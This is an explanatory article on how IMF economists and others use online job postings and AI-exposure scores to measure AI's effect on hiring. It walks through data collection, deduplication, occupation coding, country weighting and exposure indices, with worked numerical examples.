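# How the IMF used 700 million job postings to measure AI's effect on hiring

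## What the IMF study set out to measure

Economists sort online job postings by occupation and count them to see what kinds of work employers are looking for. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, several groups of economists have used these counts to look for an effect of artificial intelligence (AI) on hiring. If AI now does part of the work of programmers or bookkeepers, employers may advertise for fewer of them. In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in difficulty and monitors the world economy, published such an analysis for 19 Asian economies. A second IMF study from the same month reportedly does the same with more than 700 million postings from 110 economies.

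Both depend on a score called AI exposure, which rates how far AI can perform or assist with the tasks or abilities an occupation requires. It does not measure whether anyone in the occupation uses AI.

The global study, as described, tests whether hiring in occupations highly exposed to AI has weakened relative to hiring in less exposed ones. Its main result is unconfirmed, so there is no worldwide figure to quote. Divya Kirti, an economist in the IMF's Asia and Pacific Department, publicly presented the result for Asia at the IMF's annual meetings in Bangkok on 12 October. *IMF談亞洲徵才* (林, 2026) reports that he put the fall in demand during 2024 and 2025 at about 10 per cent for occupations where AI is more helpful, such as programming, relative to those where it is less helpful, such as work that depends on dealing with business partners and suppliers.

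The word "relative" matters because postings for exposed occupations can fall relative to others while still growing. Suppose they grow by 5 per cent over two years while postings for other occupations grow by 15 per cent. Exposed postings have then fallen by about 9 per cent relative to the others (1.05 / 1.15 ≈ 0.91). Summaries can easily omit this qualifier. The IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva (2026), wrote in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* that employer demand had "declined about 10 percent in highly AI-exposed occupations". Liu (2026), in *AI reshapes global labor market, opens new paths to entrepreneurship*, a feature for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, gives Kirti's figure in much the same form. A reader of either could easily think that the number of postings had fallen.

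### The Asian analysis and the global one

The Asian analysis is chapter 2 of the IMF's *Regional Economic Outlook* for Asia and the Pacific, published on 15 October 2026. Lee (2026), in *IMF 아시아 AI 일자리 보고서*, describes the data as about 40 million postings from economies that range from low-income to advanced, with monthly figures up to April 2026. The Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026), in a Malayalam-language article on falling recruitment in jobs that AI affects, reports the same 19 countries and a total of more than 40 million postings.

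Web and news searches did not find the global study, though they were not exhaustive and the IMF publishes in many places. The study's title, authors, exact date and series are unconfirmed, as are the 700 million postings, the 110 economies, the design and the result. It is also unclear whether the IMF issued two analyses of job postings in October 2026 or only the Asian one.

Two of the likelier places show no sign of it. One is the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), the organisation's twice-yearly survey of the world economy. Chapters 2 and 3 of the October edition deal with cost-of-living crises and with the effects of one country's corporate taxes on others. Chapter 1 covers global prospects, and its list of figures includes AI trade and AI preparedness but nothing on job postings. The other is Georgieva's post, which went up on the same day as the Asian chapter. She drew on IMF research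 for her labour-market numbers: roughly 40 per cent of jobs worldwide are exposed to AI, about 60 per cent in advanced economies, and demand in exposed Asian occupations is down by about 10 per cent. A worldwide result on postings would have fitted naturally beside these. Its absence is weak evidence, since a blog post is no catalogue and the study may have come out later in the month. (The 40 per cent, incidentally, is a share of jobs that AI could affect. It carries no information about how many employers have stopped advertising.)

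The series matters because publication by the IMF does not make a finding its official position. The *World Economic Outlook* carries a notice that its views are those of IMF staff, and not necessarily those of the Executive Directors, who form the IMF's board, or of their national authorities. A Staff Discussion Note is further from an official position. *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future* (Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a note published in that series in January, examines the new skills that employers ask for. It carries a notice that the views are the authors' alone, not necessarily those of the IMF, its board or its management, and that the series is meant to draw comments and encourage debate. If the global study appeared there, "the IMF found" would be shorthand for "some economists at the IMF found".

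On the reported figures, the global study has about seventeen times as many postings as the Asian one and covers nearly six times as many economies. It would therefore average some 6.4 million postings per economy, against 2.1 million in the Asian study. Adding more countries at the Asian study's rate would not explain that difference. The global study might reach further back in time, or include a few countries with enormous online job markets, most obviously the United States. It is also unconfirmed whether the two studies share any data. If the global data include the Asian postings, any agreement between the two results would partly reflect the same advertisements being counted in both.

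For anyone who wants to repeat or judge the global study, the unknown details of its design are a bigger problem than the missing title. The first month of data is unknown, and the comparison needs a period before November 2022 to show that the two groups of occupations moved together before ChatGPT existed. Also unknown are the exposure score and the treatment of duplicates, since the same job can appear on several sites. The weighting is unknown too, and it could decide the answer by itself. Counting every posting equally would let a handful of countries with huge job boards dominate the pool of 700 million, while counting every country equally would give an economy with sparse listings as much influence as the largest one.

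For the Asian chapter, according to Lee, the IMF economists compared occupations within the same country, industry and month, and used an exposure score from IMF work in 2023. The global study may well have done the same, but that is a guess.

### From a posting to a job

Georgieva writes in her post that employer demand in exposed Asian occupations is down by about 10 per cent, but also that "so far, there is no apparent impact on the job market". The second remark is not specifically about Asia, but both could be true even for a single country, because demand for workers and the number of people in work are different quantities, with several steps between them.

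Suppose an accounting firm in Kuala Lumpur employs 40 people, and one of its bookkeepers resigns in March. Her departure is a separation, which means a worker leaving a job by quitting, dismissal or retirement. Employment, the number of people in work at a given moment, drops to 39. Once the firm decides to replace her, it has a vacancy, which is a position an employer is trying to fill, whether or not anyone advertises it online. The manager advertises the job on the firm's own site and on a job board, and an aggregator copies the advertisement, so one vacancy produces three postings. A new bookkeeper starts work in May. This is a hire, and it brings employment back to 40.

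Hires and separations are flows, which statisticians count over a period, while employment is a stock, which they count on a date. A simple sum connects them:

employment at the end = employment at the start + hires − separations

For the firm between March and May, this comes to 40 + 1 − 1 = 40. Postings are not in the sum because they affect employment only through the hires they lead to.

Now suppose that the firm had bought software that matches invoices to payments. The bookkeeper resigns as before, but the manager decides that the remaining staff can handle the workload. The firm posts no vacancy and hires no one, so employment stays at 39. The bookkeeper left by choice, so nobody has lost a job to AI in the ordinary sense, but whoever would have started in May has missed out on one without knowing it. Researchers can detect this kind of change by counting postings, where it shows up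 as three missing advertisements or one, depending on how they handle duplicates.

A count of job postings can be misleading. If a manager fills a vacancy by calling a former colleague, the hire happens without a posting. A firm may also leave an old advertisement up to collect CVs when it has no job to fill.

Something like the software story seems to have happened in Denmark. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a working paper from the Danish central bank, matched a survey of firms' AI use to monthly payroll records and followed the firms that first used AI in 2023. It compared each firm's employment with its existing trend. By late 2025 adopters had fallen below trend by 11 per cent more than non-adopters had. The gap came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and it was wider in AI-exposed occupations, at 25 per cent below trend against 7 per cent elsewhere.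 All of it came from adopters with the equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time staff, and the shrinking firms employ too few people to move the national total. Hiring can therefore weaken sharply in one part of an economy while overall employment barely changes, which is roughly the combination Georgieva described. The Danish evidence comes from payrolls in one small, rich country, and it doesn't show whether job postings there fell too.

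The IMF economists counted job advertisements, which news coverage tends to conflate with hiring. Lee and Mathrubhumi both describe "hiring" as falling in their headlines.

### Why economists count postings

One advantage of counting job postings, rather than hires or employment, is speed. Postings accumulate daily, and researchers can total them by the month. Employers also usually advertise before hiring, so a change in demand should show in postings before it shows in employment. The New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, used postings as early evidence for this reason. Its *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026) tested whether US postings for exposed occupations had fallen disproportionately since ChatGPT's release, using data that Lightcast gathers from company career pages, job boards and aggregators. It found little sign of a distinct AI effect,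 which is one reason to be careful with the Asian result.

Postings are also detailed. Each has a job title and usually a list of duties and skills, so researchers can match it to an occupation and that occupation's exposure score. A monthly household survey rarely reaches enough web developers or claims clerks to track either group closely, especially in a small country. The text of postings also lets researchers study what employers ask for as well as how many people they want. Kirti covered both in his talk. As Liu quotes him, employers "do still want people in these jobs" but now want workers who can use AI to do more. A count of postings would miss this change in requirements, because an employer who replaces an ad for a programmer with an ad for a programmer who can direct AI tools has still posted one ad.

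Job postings also offer wider coverage than official vacancy surveys, in which a statistical office asks employers how many positions they are trying to fill. Many countries run no such survey, and those that do often publish the results by industry, which doesn't help a study that compares occupations. Coverage was probably the deciding consideration for a study of 110 economies, as it is hard to think of an official source that includes so many countries in enough detail.

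The postings cover many economies, but unevenly. 林 also reports on *Skills That Pay*, a June 2026 Asian Development Bank working paper based on about 6 million Indeed postings in six economies. It cautions that online postings more readily capture formal, urban employers who are comfortable with digital tools. In a country where most people farm, trade in markets or work without a contract, a farmhand's job will almost certainly not appear online, though a bookkeeper's may well. The less exposed occupations in the data are therefore those that formal city employers advertise, a narrower comparison group than the label suggests. Expanding from 19 economies to 110 would probably add more countries like this, so the larger sample would not necessarily be more representative.

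## Collecting and pooling postings from many countries

Economists who study job postings usually get them from a company that gathers advertisements from the web, removes duplicates and adds labels, so much of the measurement happens before the economists receive the data. The global study's data supplier and processing steps are unconfirmed, like the rest of its design. For the Asian chapter's comparison, the IMF economists needed each posting labeled with at least its occupation, industry, country and month. A global version would need much the same labels.

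The steps that produce these labels are fairly standard, and a mistake in any of them can look like a change in demand. Leaving aside advertisements with no real job behind them, the number of postings for an occupation is a product:

postings = vacancies × share of vacancies that reach a tracked website × postings counted per advertised vacancy

Only the number of vacancies measures demand for workers. The other two terms depend on websites, recruiting habits and software. Because the terms multiply, a constant error does not affect percentage changes. If each vacancy always produces two postings, a 10 per cent fall in vacancies still means a 10 per cent fall in postings. An error that grows by the same proportion in every occupation distorts the total but not a comparison between exposed and less exposed occupations. That comparison is distorted when an error changes over time and changes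 more for one group than for the other.

### Gathering the advertisements

A program called a scraper visits a list of websites, often daily, downloads each advertisement and picks out the title, employer, location, date and text. Suppliers that want broad coverage combine postings from many kinds of site, as Lightcast does for the US postings that Liberty Street Economics used.

The main alternative is to use the records of a single job site. *Skills That Pay* (Adrjan, Aoki and colleagues, 2026), the Asian Development Bank (ADB) working paper, used postings from Indeed, where Adrjan and Aoki both work. According to 林, the postings cover Australia, India, South Korea, Malaysia, the Philippines and Singapore from January 2019 to December 2024. Researchers who use a site's own records don't have to deal with broken scrapers, and it helps to have colleagues who know how the data were produced.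 But the counts depend on how popular the site is with employers, and Indeed is unlikely to have been equally popular in all six economies or throughout the six years.

When postings come from many sites, the main danger is that the list of sites changes. Suppose a supplier tracks a general job board with 1,200 programming postings a month and a specialist technology board with another 800. If the technology board redesigns its pages and the scraper stops working, recorded programming postings fall by 40 per cent while nursing postings stay the same. The data then show a sharp relative decline in an occupation that scores highly on most measures of AI exposure, even though demand hasn't changed. Specialist boards probably matter more for programmers and designers than for cooks and drivers, so losing a site may not affect both groups equally.

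After ChatGPT's release, website owners had a new reason to block scrapers, because AI companies were collecting text from the web to train their models. If job boards blocked scrapers, data suppliers may have missed postings in the same years that economists were looking for an effect of AI. It is unknown whether this happened to any of the IMF's sources.

Anyone with counts for each website can easily spot a broken scraper, because one site's postings drop to zero in every occupation on the same date. Economists who receive only the combined total may see just a modest dip. One precaution is to keep only the sites that the supplier tracked for the whole period. But employers move to new sites, and in a fixed list their departure will look like a slow decline in hiring. In some of the 110 economies, a fixed list might contain only one or two job boards.

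### Removing duplicates

The bookkeeping vacancy in Kuala Lumpur produced three postings. The number of sites per vacancy changes, so a count of all postings can rise or fall even when the number of vacancies stays the same.

An employer might advertise one vacancy on two sites in 2022 and a similar vacancy on one site in 2026, perhaps because it has cut its recruitment budget or a job board has closed. If duplicates are not removed, the count falls by 50 per cent, from two to one, even though the employer wanted one worker in both years.

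The simplest way to find duplicates is to look for identical text. This misses copies that an aggregator has shortened or reformatted, so suppliers can also match postings on employer, job title and location within a set period, such as 60 days, or calculate how similar two texts are and merge those above a threshold. A strict rule leaves copies in the data, while a loose one merges separate jobs, such as a hospital group's identical advertisements for nurses on five different wards. With a 60-day window, an employer that renews an unfilled vacancy after three months may also appear to have a second one.

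Even a good filter for duplicate postings can leave a sizeable error. Suppose 1,000 vacancies in 2022 each appear on two sites, and the filter catches 90 per cent of the copies. The remaining 100 copies bring the count to 1,100. If 1,000 vacancies in 2026 each appear on only one site, the count is 1,000. It has fallen by 9 per cent with no change in demand, which is close to the decline the IMF economists found in Asia. But duplicates could explain that whole decline only if copying had stopped entirely for exposed occupations and continued as before for the others, and it is hard to think of a reason why it would. A smaller difference in copying between the groups, accounting for one or two percentage points of the decline, is easier to believe.

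Filters can't correct some kinds of miscounting. For example, a call centre may recruit 20 people with one advertisement. If it later needs only 10, it still posts one advertisement, so the count stays the same even though demand has halved.

To judge the deduplication, a reader would want the ratio of raw to deduplicated postings for each occupation and year. If the ratio were steady, duplicates would be unlikely to explain a trend. If it had dropped for programmers after 2022 but held steady for cooks, the size of the decline in programmer postings would depend heavily on how well the filter removed duplicates.

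### Turning job titles into occupation codes

Employers write job titles however they like, but exposure scores apply to standard occupations, so researchers have to match each title to an occupation. Studies across countries usually use the International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO), whose current version dates from 2008 and has 436 detailed occupations. For example, accountants have the code 2411, and accounting and bookkeeping clerks have 4311. Many countries have their own systems, which researchers can convert to ISCO with a table of equivalents, although the categories don't always correspond one to one.

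Broad occupation headings would be nearly useless for comparing exposed and less exposed occupations, since ISCO classes both software developers and nurses as "professionals". They do suit a study of where AI skills are in demand. *Demand for AI skills in jobs*, an earlier working paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reports that many AI-related jobs fall under headings such as "professionals" and "technicians and associated professionals".

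A supplier can code job titles by occupation with a dictionary, a statistical model trained on hand-coded examples, or a large language model that reads the whole advertisement. The full text helps with vague titles such as "associate" or "coordinator", and it lets the supplier label more than occupation. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) sorted Lightcast postings by seniority, required experience and expected use of AI tools as well as by occupation. Adrjan and colleagues used a language model to grade the digital and AI skills that each posting required. The model distinguished using existing AI tools from developing AI systems, and 林 reports that two people then checked a sample of its answers by hand. The same kind of check would also suit occupation coding, provided that the sample includes every major language and year in the data, because a model that does well on English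 titles from Singapore may do badly on Thai or Vietnamese ones.

If coding errors are random and equally common throughout, they make a real effect look smaller. Suppose each group has 1,000 postings, and exposed postings fall by 10 per cent while the others stay level. If 10 per cent of each group's postings are wrongly placed in the other group, the measured exposed group starts with 900 exposed postings and 100 others, and falls to 810 + 100 = 910. The measured comparison group falls from 1,000 to 900 + 90 = 990. The measured relative decline is then about 8 per cent (910 / 990 ≈ 0.92) instead of 10.

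Errors that grow over time can bias the estimate in either direction, and AI itself gives employers a reason to change job titles. Georgieva mentions prompt engineering and building AI agents as new roles, but a classification from 2008 has no code for a prompt engineer. If an employer that used to advertise for a programmer now advertises for an "AI agent builder", the coding software might assign a programming code, a quite different code or no code. In the last two cases, programming postings fall although the employer wants much the same person. A rising share of postings without a code would be a warning sign, especially if many of them mention AI. Changing the coding software halfway through the period also causes a jump at the date of the change, which the supplier can avoid by recoding the old postings with the new software.

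### Assigning industry and country

Job postings seldom name the employer's industry, so the supplier usually has to find it by matching the employer's name to a business register or company database. The same name may be spelled in different ways, and small firms may be missing from the database. Studies that need to link postings to firms can therefore end up with a small part of the original data. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* links postings to individual firms, and its sample contains about 18 per cent of Lightcast's postings.

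Recruitment agencies can also cause postings to be assigned to the wrong industry. An agency recruiting a programmer for a bank often leaves out the bank's name, so the posting is counted under employment services instead of finance, which *Demand for AI skills in jobs* found to be among the three most AI job-intensive sectors in every country it considered. A comparison within industries would then group the programmer's posting with advertisements for temporary warehouse staff. If banks switched from agencies to direct recruitment after 2022, programming postings would fall in employment services and rise in finance with no change in the total. Economists can test for this by removing agency postings and estimating the result again.

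Most advertisements give a location, which seems to make country the easiest label to assign, but remote jobs are an exception. A multinational may advertise one remote position in ten countries, creating ten postings that a filter working country by country won't merge. Or it may give the location as "Asia", so the supplier has to discard the posting or guess the country. Jobs that people can do from home are mostly office jobs, which also tend to have high exposure scores, so the rise and partial retreat of remote work could affect the exposed group more. The IMF economists seem to have considered this overlap in the Asian chapter, since Lee says they controlled separately for whether an occupation's work can be done from home.

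### Counting by month

Once each posting has its labels, researchers count postings in each combination of country, industry, occupation and month. They can count either the advertisements that first appeared during the month or those that were live on a given day. The two can move differently, because the number of live advertisements depends on how long each stays up:

live postings ≈ new postings per month × average duration in months

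If employers post 1,000 new advertisements a month and each stays up for one month, about 1,000 are live at any time. If employers take longer to choose candidates and the average advertisement stays up for a month and a half, 1,500 are live, even though employers are posting no more than before. New postings are therefore a better measure of new demand for workers than live postings. To count them, the supplier must know when each advertisement first appeared, but some sites refresh the date whenever an employer renews it.

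Counts for the latest months can change between data deliveries because suppliers often find advertisements or identify duplicates late. The Asian data end in April 2026, six months before the IMF published the chapter, which leaves time for most corrections.

Fine categories also leave few postings in each combination of country, industry, occupation and month. With 110 economies, the 21 broad industries of the United Nations classification, 436 occupations and five years of monthly data, there are about 60 million combinations, so 700 million postings would give an average of fewer than 12 in each. Since postings cluster in large countries and common occupations, most combinations in small countries would contain none. Economists often analyse the logarithm of a count so that they can work in percentage changes, but zero has no logarithm. If they drop the empty combinations, they discard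 some of the cases in which employers stopped advertising. They can avoid this by using broader categories or a statistical model that accepts zeros, such as a Poisson regression.

### Weighting the countries

Researchers who pool postings from many countries have to decide how much weight to give each country. The example below uses two invented countries in which postings for exposed occupations fall at very different rates.

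| | Postings before | Postings after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 900,000 | 882,000 | −2% |
| Country B | 100,000 | 80,000 | −20% |
| Both together | 1,000,000 | 962,000 | −3.8% |

Weighting by postings gives a fall of 3.8 per cent, because country A supplies nine-tenths of the data. This figure measures the change in postings as a whole. A simple average of the two countries gives a fall of 11 per cent, which measures the change in a typical country.

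Neither figure is very informative about a typical worker. Country B may have few postings because its employers recruit offline, rather than because it is small. If it has 60 per cent of the two countries' workers, weighting by employment gives a fall of 12.8 per cent (0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 20). Most readers of a headline about hiring "worldwide" probably think of something like this third figure, though it assumes that country B's few online postings represent all of its employers.

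Real job markets are about as uneven in size as the invented ones. *Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI*, a World Bank working paper by Liu, Wang and Yu, uses 285 million Lightcast postings from the United States alone, going back to 2018. If the global study's 700 million included that many American postings, the United States would supply about two-fifths of the pool, and the other 109 countries would average fewer than 4 million each. A result weighted by postings would then depend largely on the United States, with a few other big markets making up much of the rest. Leaving out the largest countries one at a time would show how much each one affects the estimate.

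A changing mix of countries can create a trend by itself. Jaumotte and colleagues found that about one vacancy in ten in advanced economies lists at least one new skill, and that the share in emerging economies is about half as large. In a pool split evenly between the two, about 7.5 per cent of postings would list a new skill. If the supplier then added job boards in emerging economies until these provided 70 per cent of the postings, the share would drop to 6.5 per cent even though no employer had changed its requirements. The set of countries can also differ between studies. An earlier study of Indeed postings, described on ADB's event page *Skills that Pay* (2025), covered seven countries in the region, while the 2026 paper covers six.

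Comparing occupations within each country and month, as the IMF economists did for Asia, removes this problem with the mix. Economists usually do this with fixed effects, which are regression terms that absorb whatever a country's postings have in common in a given month. This doesn't settle how much each country should count, because the regression still averages the countries' separate gaps between occupations into one number, and a country with more postings or fewer empty categories can have more influence on that average.

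### Who is missing

Many jobs are also never advertised online. Informal work, meaning work without a contract or social protection, accounts for more than half of employment worldwide, and few people find it through a job board. A family restaurant puts a sign in the window, a builder asks his crew if they know anyone who needs work, and a small-town clinic asks around or posts in a private chat group that no scraper can read. Large formal employers also hire through acquaintances, especially for senior positions. Adrjan and colleagues face this limitation in all six of their economies, and according to 林 they acknowledge that it affects what their postings can show about the labour market as a whole.

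Collecting more postings of the same kind does nothing to solve the problem. Suppose exposed occupations make up 20 per cent of all vacancies in a country but 35 per cent of those online. In a random sample of n online postings, the typical random error in the measured share is

√(0.35 × 0.65 / n)

For 10,000 postings this comes to about half a percentage point, and for 700 million to about 0.002 of a point. The larger sample measures the online share almost perfectly, and it is still 15 points away from the true figure. (The formula flatters the large sample a little, because postings are not independent of one another. One retailer can add thousands in a week.)

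Online postings can give the wrong number of vacancies and still measure changes over time accurately if online and offline employers behave alike, but they may not. Suppose a country has 100,000 clerical vacancies, of which 30,000 appear online. Suppose also that employers who recruit online are more comfortable with software and adopt AI sooner, so their vacancies fall by 10 per cent while the other 70,000 do not change. Postings then fall by 10 per cent, but total vacancies fall by only 3 per cent. Postings could also understate a fall, because online data tend to miss small firms, and in the Danish payroll study smaller adopters accounted for the whole gap in employment.

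The share of vacancies posted online also changes over time, and this may be the most serious problem for the relative comparison. Suppose that vacancies for programmers and for cooks are both flat from 2022 to 2026. Programming vacancies moved online long ago, and nine in ten are posted there throughout. Restaurants are still moving online, and the share of cooks' vacancies posted there rises from 30 to 33 per cent. Postings for cooks therefore grow by 10 per cent while those for programmers stay flat, so programmers show a relative decline of 9 per cent, about the size of the Asian result. There is some evidence against this explanation in Asia. According to Lee, postings for more and less exposed jobs moved nearly in step before November 2022, and a steady shift of less exposed jobs to the web would have made them diverge earlier. This evidence does not rule out a shift that sped up after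 2022.

Researchers can correct part of the bias by weighting postings to match official employment figures. If clerks hold 5 per cent of a country's jobs but account for 10 per cent of its postings, each clerical posting gets a weight of one half. This corrects the mix of occupations but can't account for employers who don't post jobs online, such as a shopkeeper who hires a neighbour. A better test is to compare the trend in postings with an official vacancy survey, which collects data directly from a sample of employers, including some that never advertise. But good surveys exist mostly in rich countries, where online coverage is least likely to be the problem.

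## Scoring occupations by exposure to AI

Economists use an exposure score to decide which occupations AI could affect, and a different score can give a different result from the same postings. The score and cut-off used in the global study are unconfirmed. For the Asian chapter, Lee names the index from *Labor Market Exposure to AI*, an IMF working paper by Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023). This index is an adjusted version of one that Felten, Raj and Seamans published in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence* (2021).

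### Linking AI to human abilities

Felten and his co-authors began with ten applications of AI in which researchers had been making progress, such as image recognition, translation, language modelling and strategy games. They took a list of 52 human abilities, such as written comprehension and trunk strength, from O*NET, a US government database of occupations. They then asked gig workers in an online survey whether each application was related to each ability, and used the answers to give every pair a relatedness score between 0 and 1.

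An ability's exposure is the sum of its ten relatedness scores:

A_j = x_1j + x_2j + … + x_10j

An occupation's score, called AI Occupational Exposure (AIOE), is a weighted average of the exposure of its abilities:

AIOE_k = Σ_j (A_j × L_jk × I_jk) / Σ_j (L_jk × I_jk)

Here j is an ability, k is an occupation, and x_1j is the relatedness of the first application to ability j. L_jk is the level of ability j that occupation k requires, and I_jk is the importance of that ability to the occupation. Both come from O*NET. The sums run over all 52 abilities.

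Suppose there were only two abilities, written comprehension with an exposure of 7 and manual dexterity with an exposure of 2. Each ability's weight is its level times its importance in the occupation. If a bookkeeper's weights were 12 for comprehension and 3 for dexterity, the occupation's score would be (7 × 12 + 2 × 3) / 15 = 6. If a cook's weights were 4 and 11, the score would be about 3.3. Felten and his co-authors rescaled their results so that the average occupation has a score of 0, and a score of 1 means one standard deviation above average. Most office jobs and professions score high, and physical work such as roofing or dancing scores low.

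A high AIOE can be good or bad for a worker. Felten and his co-authors deliberately left open whether AI would replace people in an exposed occupation or help them.

### Adding complementarity

Pizzinelli and colleagues tried to separate those two possibilities. They went back to O*NET for features of each occupation's working conditions, including face-to-face discussion, responsibility for other people's health, the consequences of a mistake and how structured the work is, and added how much education and training the occupation requires. They reasoned that people are unlikely to let AI work unsupervised where an error could kill someone, so it will probably assist a human instead. They also expected workers with longer training to learn to use AI more easily. The average of these features is the occupation's potential complementarity, θ (theta), which lies between 0 and 1.

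The adjusted score reduces exposure where complementarity is high:

C-AIOE_k = AIOE_k × [1 − (θ_k − θ_min)]

θ_k is the complementarity of occupation k, and θ_min is the lowest value for any occupation. The occupation with the lowest complementarity therefore keeps its full exposure score.

Take a bookkeeping clerk and a hospital doctor, with invented scores and a θ_min of 0.40:

| | AIOE | θ | C-AIOE |
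|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping clerk | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.72 × 0.95 ≈ 0.68 |
| Hospital doctor | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 × 0.65 ≈ 0.46 |

The adjustment creates a wide gap between two occupations that had nearly equal scores. If the median occupation scored 0.60 on the first measure and 0.50 on the second, the doctor would move from the exposed group to the less exposed one, while the clerk would remain in the exposed group.

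Anyone repeating the calculation needs a version of AIOE with no negative values. On the scale centred on zero, below-average occupations have negative scores, and multiplying a negative score by 0.65 would raise it towards zero. High complementarity would then make the occupation look more exposed.

The adjustment also moves many well-paid professionals out of the exposed group, leaving a larger proportion of clerks. This happens because high earners are more likely to be in occupations with both high exposure and high complementarity, as Pizzinelli and colleagues found. Melina (2024), in slides on IMF research covering Britain, the United States, Brazil, Colombia, South Africa and India, likewise found that exposure was spread across the income range but potential gains from AI rose with income.

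Some evidence suggests that the distinction matters. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found in US payroll records that employment changes were concentrated in occupations where AI automates work rather than augmenting it. If the same is true of hiring, an index that groups both kinds of occupation together will dilute the effect. Liu and colleagues made a similar distinction for US postings by comparing occupations with high and low vulnerability to substitution by AI.

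But θ is partly a forecast about law and custom. If a government allowed AI to make decisions that now require a doctor's signature, doctors there would lose some of their protection, but the O*NET figures behind θ wouldn't change. The equal weighting is also a choice. Someone who thinks the consequences of errors matter much more than public speaking could weight the same features differently and get a different ranking.

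It isn't clear whether the Asian chapter used the adjusted score. Lee describes the index as a rating of how well AI can imitate the abilities that an occupation requires, which fits plain AIOE, but the 2023 paper contains both measures. A passing example in Kirti's Bangkok talk is weak evidence for the adjusted score. He said AI is less helpful in work that depends on dealing with business partners and suppliers. Much of that is office work, which tends to score high on AIOE, but face-to-face discussion is one of the features that lower the adjusted score. IMF economists have also used a third option, singling out occupations with high exposure and low complementarity, as Jaumotte and colleagues did.

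### Choosing a cut-off

Dividing occupations into "exposed" and "less exposed" groups requires a cut-off score on the index. Lee gives no cut-off for the Asian chapter. IMF studies often use the median, so an occupation counts as exposed if it scores higher than half of all occupations. Economists can also compare the top third with the bottom third, or use the scores directly in a regression without forming groups.

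These choices give different figures even when the pattern is the same. Suppose occupations with equal numbers of postings are ranked from least to most exposed, and the decline in postings grows steadily from 0 per cent at the bottom of the ranking to 12 per cent at the top.

| Comparison | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Top half against bottom half | 6 |
| Top third against bottom third | 8 |
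| Top third against all the rest | 6 |
| One standard deviation more exposure | about 3.5 |

A study that reports 8 and one that reports 3.5 could therefore be consistent. The Asian figure of about 10 per cent has the same ambiguity. If it compares the more exposed half of occupations with the less exposed half, the most exposed occupations have probably fallen by more than 10 per cent relative to the least exposed. If it compares only the most and least exposed occupations, the typical exposed occupation has fallen by less.

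The median rule also makes half of all occupations "exposed" by definition. The IMF's estimate that about 40 per cent of jobs worldwide are exposed, which Georgieva repeated in her post, goes back to work that used this rule. It means that about 40 per cent of workers are in occupations in the upper half of the ranking, and it would be the same if AI became twice as capable in every occupation.

Other indices and cut-offs give quite different totals. People Matters, an Indian human resources publication, reports an estimate that about 17 per cent of global employment is in moderately exposed jobs, where AI is more likely to assist workers, and about 8 per cent is in highly exposed jobs, where the risk of automation is much greater. Together these make 25 per cent, well below 40 per cent, and the 8 per cent figure may be more relevant to replacement alone.

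### Rating tasks instead of abilities

Abilities are rather abstract. Bookkeepers need written comprehension, but an employer pays them to reconcile accounts and send invoices, and AI may be good at one of these tasks and poor at the other. Many newer indices therefore score tasks instead.

A widely used example comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (2024), by Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock. They counted a task as directly exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality. A second category covered tasks for which this would be possible only with additional software built around the model. Their main score counts the second kind at half weight:

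exposure = share of tasks directly exposed + 0.5 × share exposed with additional software

If a bookkeeper has 20 tasks, of which 6 are directly exposed and 8 need additional software, the score is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. Counting only the directly exposed tasks would give 0.3, and counting the tasks that need software at full weight would give 0.7. The half weight was a reasonable compromise in 2023, when few such tools existed. Developers have since built many, so 0.7 may now be more accurate.

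Eloundou and her co-authors had both people and a language model, GPT-4, rate the tasks. A model can rate thousands of tasks in an afternoon, and researchers can repeat the ratings whenever the technology changes. But the model rates each task from a one-line description, which can leave out much of the work. For example, "send invoices to clients" leaves out arguing with clients who won't pay, so a human rater using that description would miss it too.

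The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, also scores tasks, but its index uses ISCO, the international classification of occupations. Researchers who have coded postings from many countries in ISCO can therefore apply it without first converting US occupation codes. The index accounts for both the average score of an occupation's tasks and how much the scores vary, which the average alone doesn't show. For example, an occupation in which every task scores 0.5 has the same average as one in which half the tasks score 0.9 and half score 0.1. AI could take over half of the second job, but someone would still have to do the rest.

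### Measuring actual use

All these indices estimate what AI could do, but AI companies also have records of what people ask it to do. Anthropic publishes the Anthropic Economic Index, which sorts conversations with its model Claude by the occupational task they resemble. Researchers at Microsoft have scored occupations using conversations with the company's Copilot assistant. Records like these can also show whether people hand a task over completely or work through it with the AI, the distinction θ is meant to predict.

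*Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026), an IMF working paper, compares countries using five waves of the Anthropic index, from January 2025 to February 2026. It uses two measures. The first is the labour cost of the time AI currently saves, for which Fan and Nguyen give an indicative figure of $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4 per cent of GDP. The second is how concentrated the value of AI use is across occupations. In high-income economies it averages 0.4 to 0.5 and is falling in many countries. In developing economies it is close to 1, which means nearly all the value comes from a small group of professionals.

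An index based on potential is awkward for a study of 110 economies. In a poor country, it might classify clerks, accountants, programmers and call-centre staff as exposed, even if only the programmers and a few others use AI much. Any effect on programmers' postings would then be averaged with many postings that AI has hardly affected. For example, if programmers account for a fifth of the exposed group's postings, and their postings fall by 20 per cent while the rest stay level, the group's total falls by 4 per cent.

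Use is an imperfect substitute for exposure. Conversations with one company's model reflect that company's customers, and programmers use Claude unusually heavily. A student who asks for help with accounting homework can look much like an accountant at work. The estimate must also leave out some large economies, because the $2.7 trillion and the 3.4 per cent together imply a combined GDP of about $79 trillion, well short of world output. China is probably one of the missing economies, as Anthropic does not offer Claude there.

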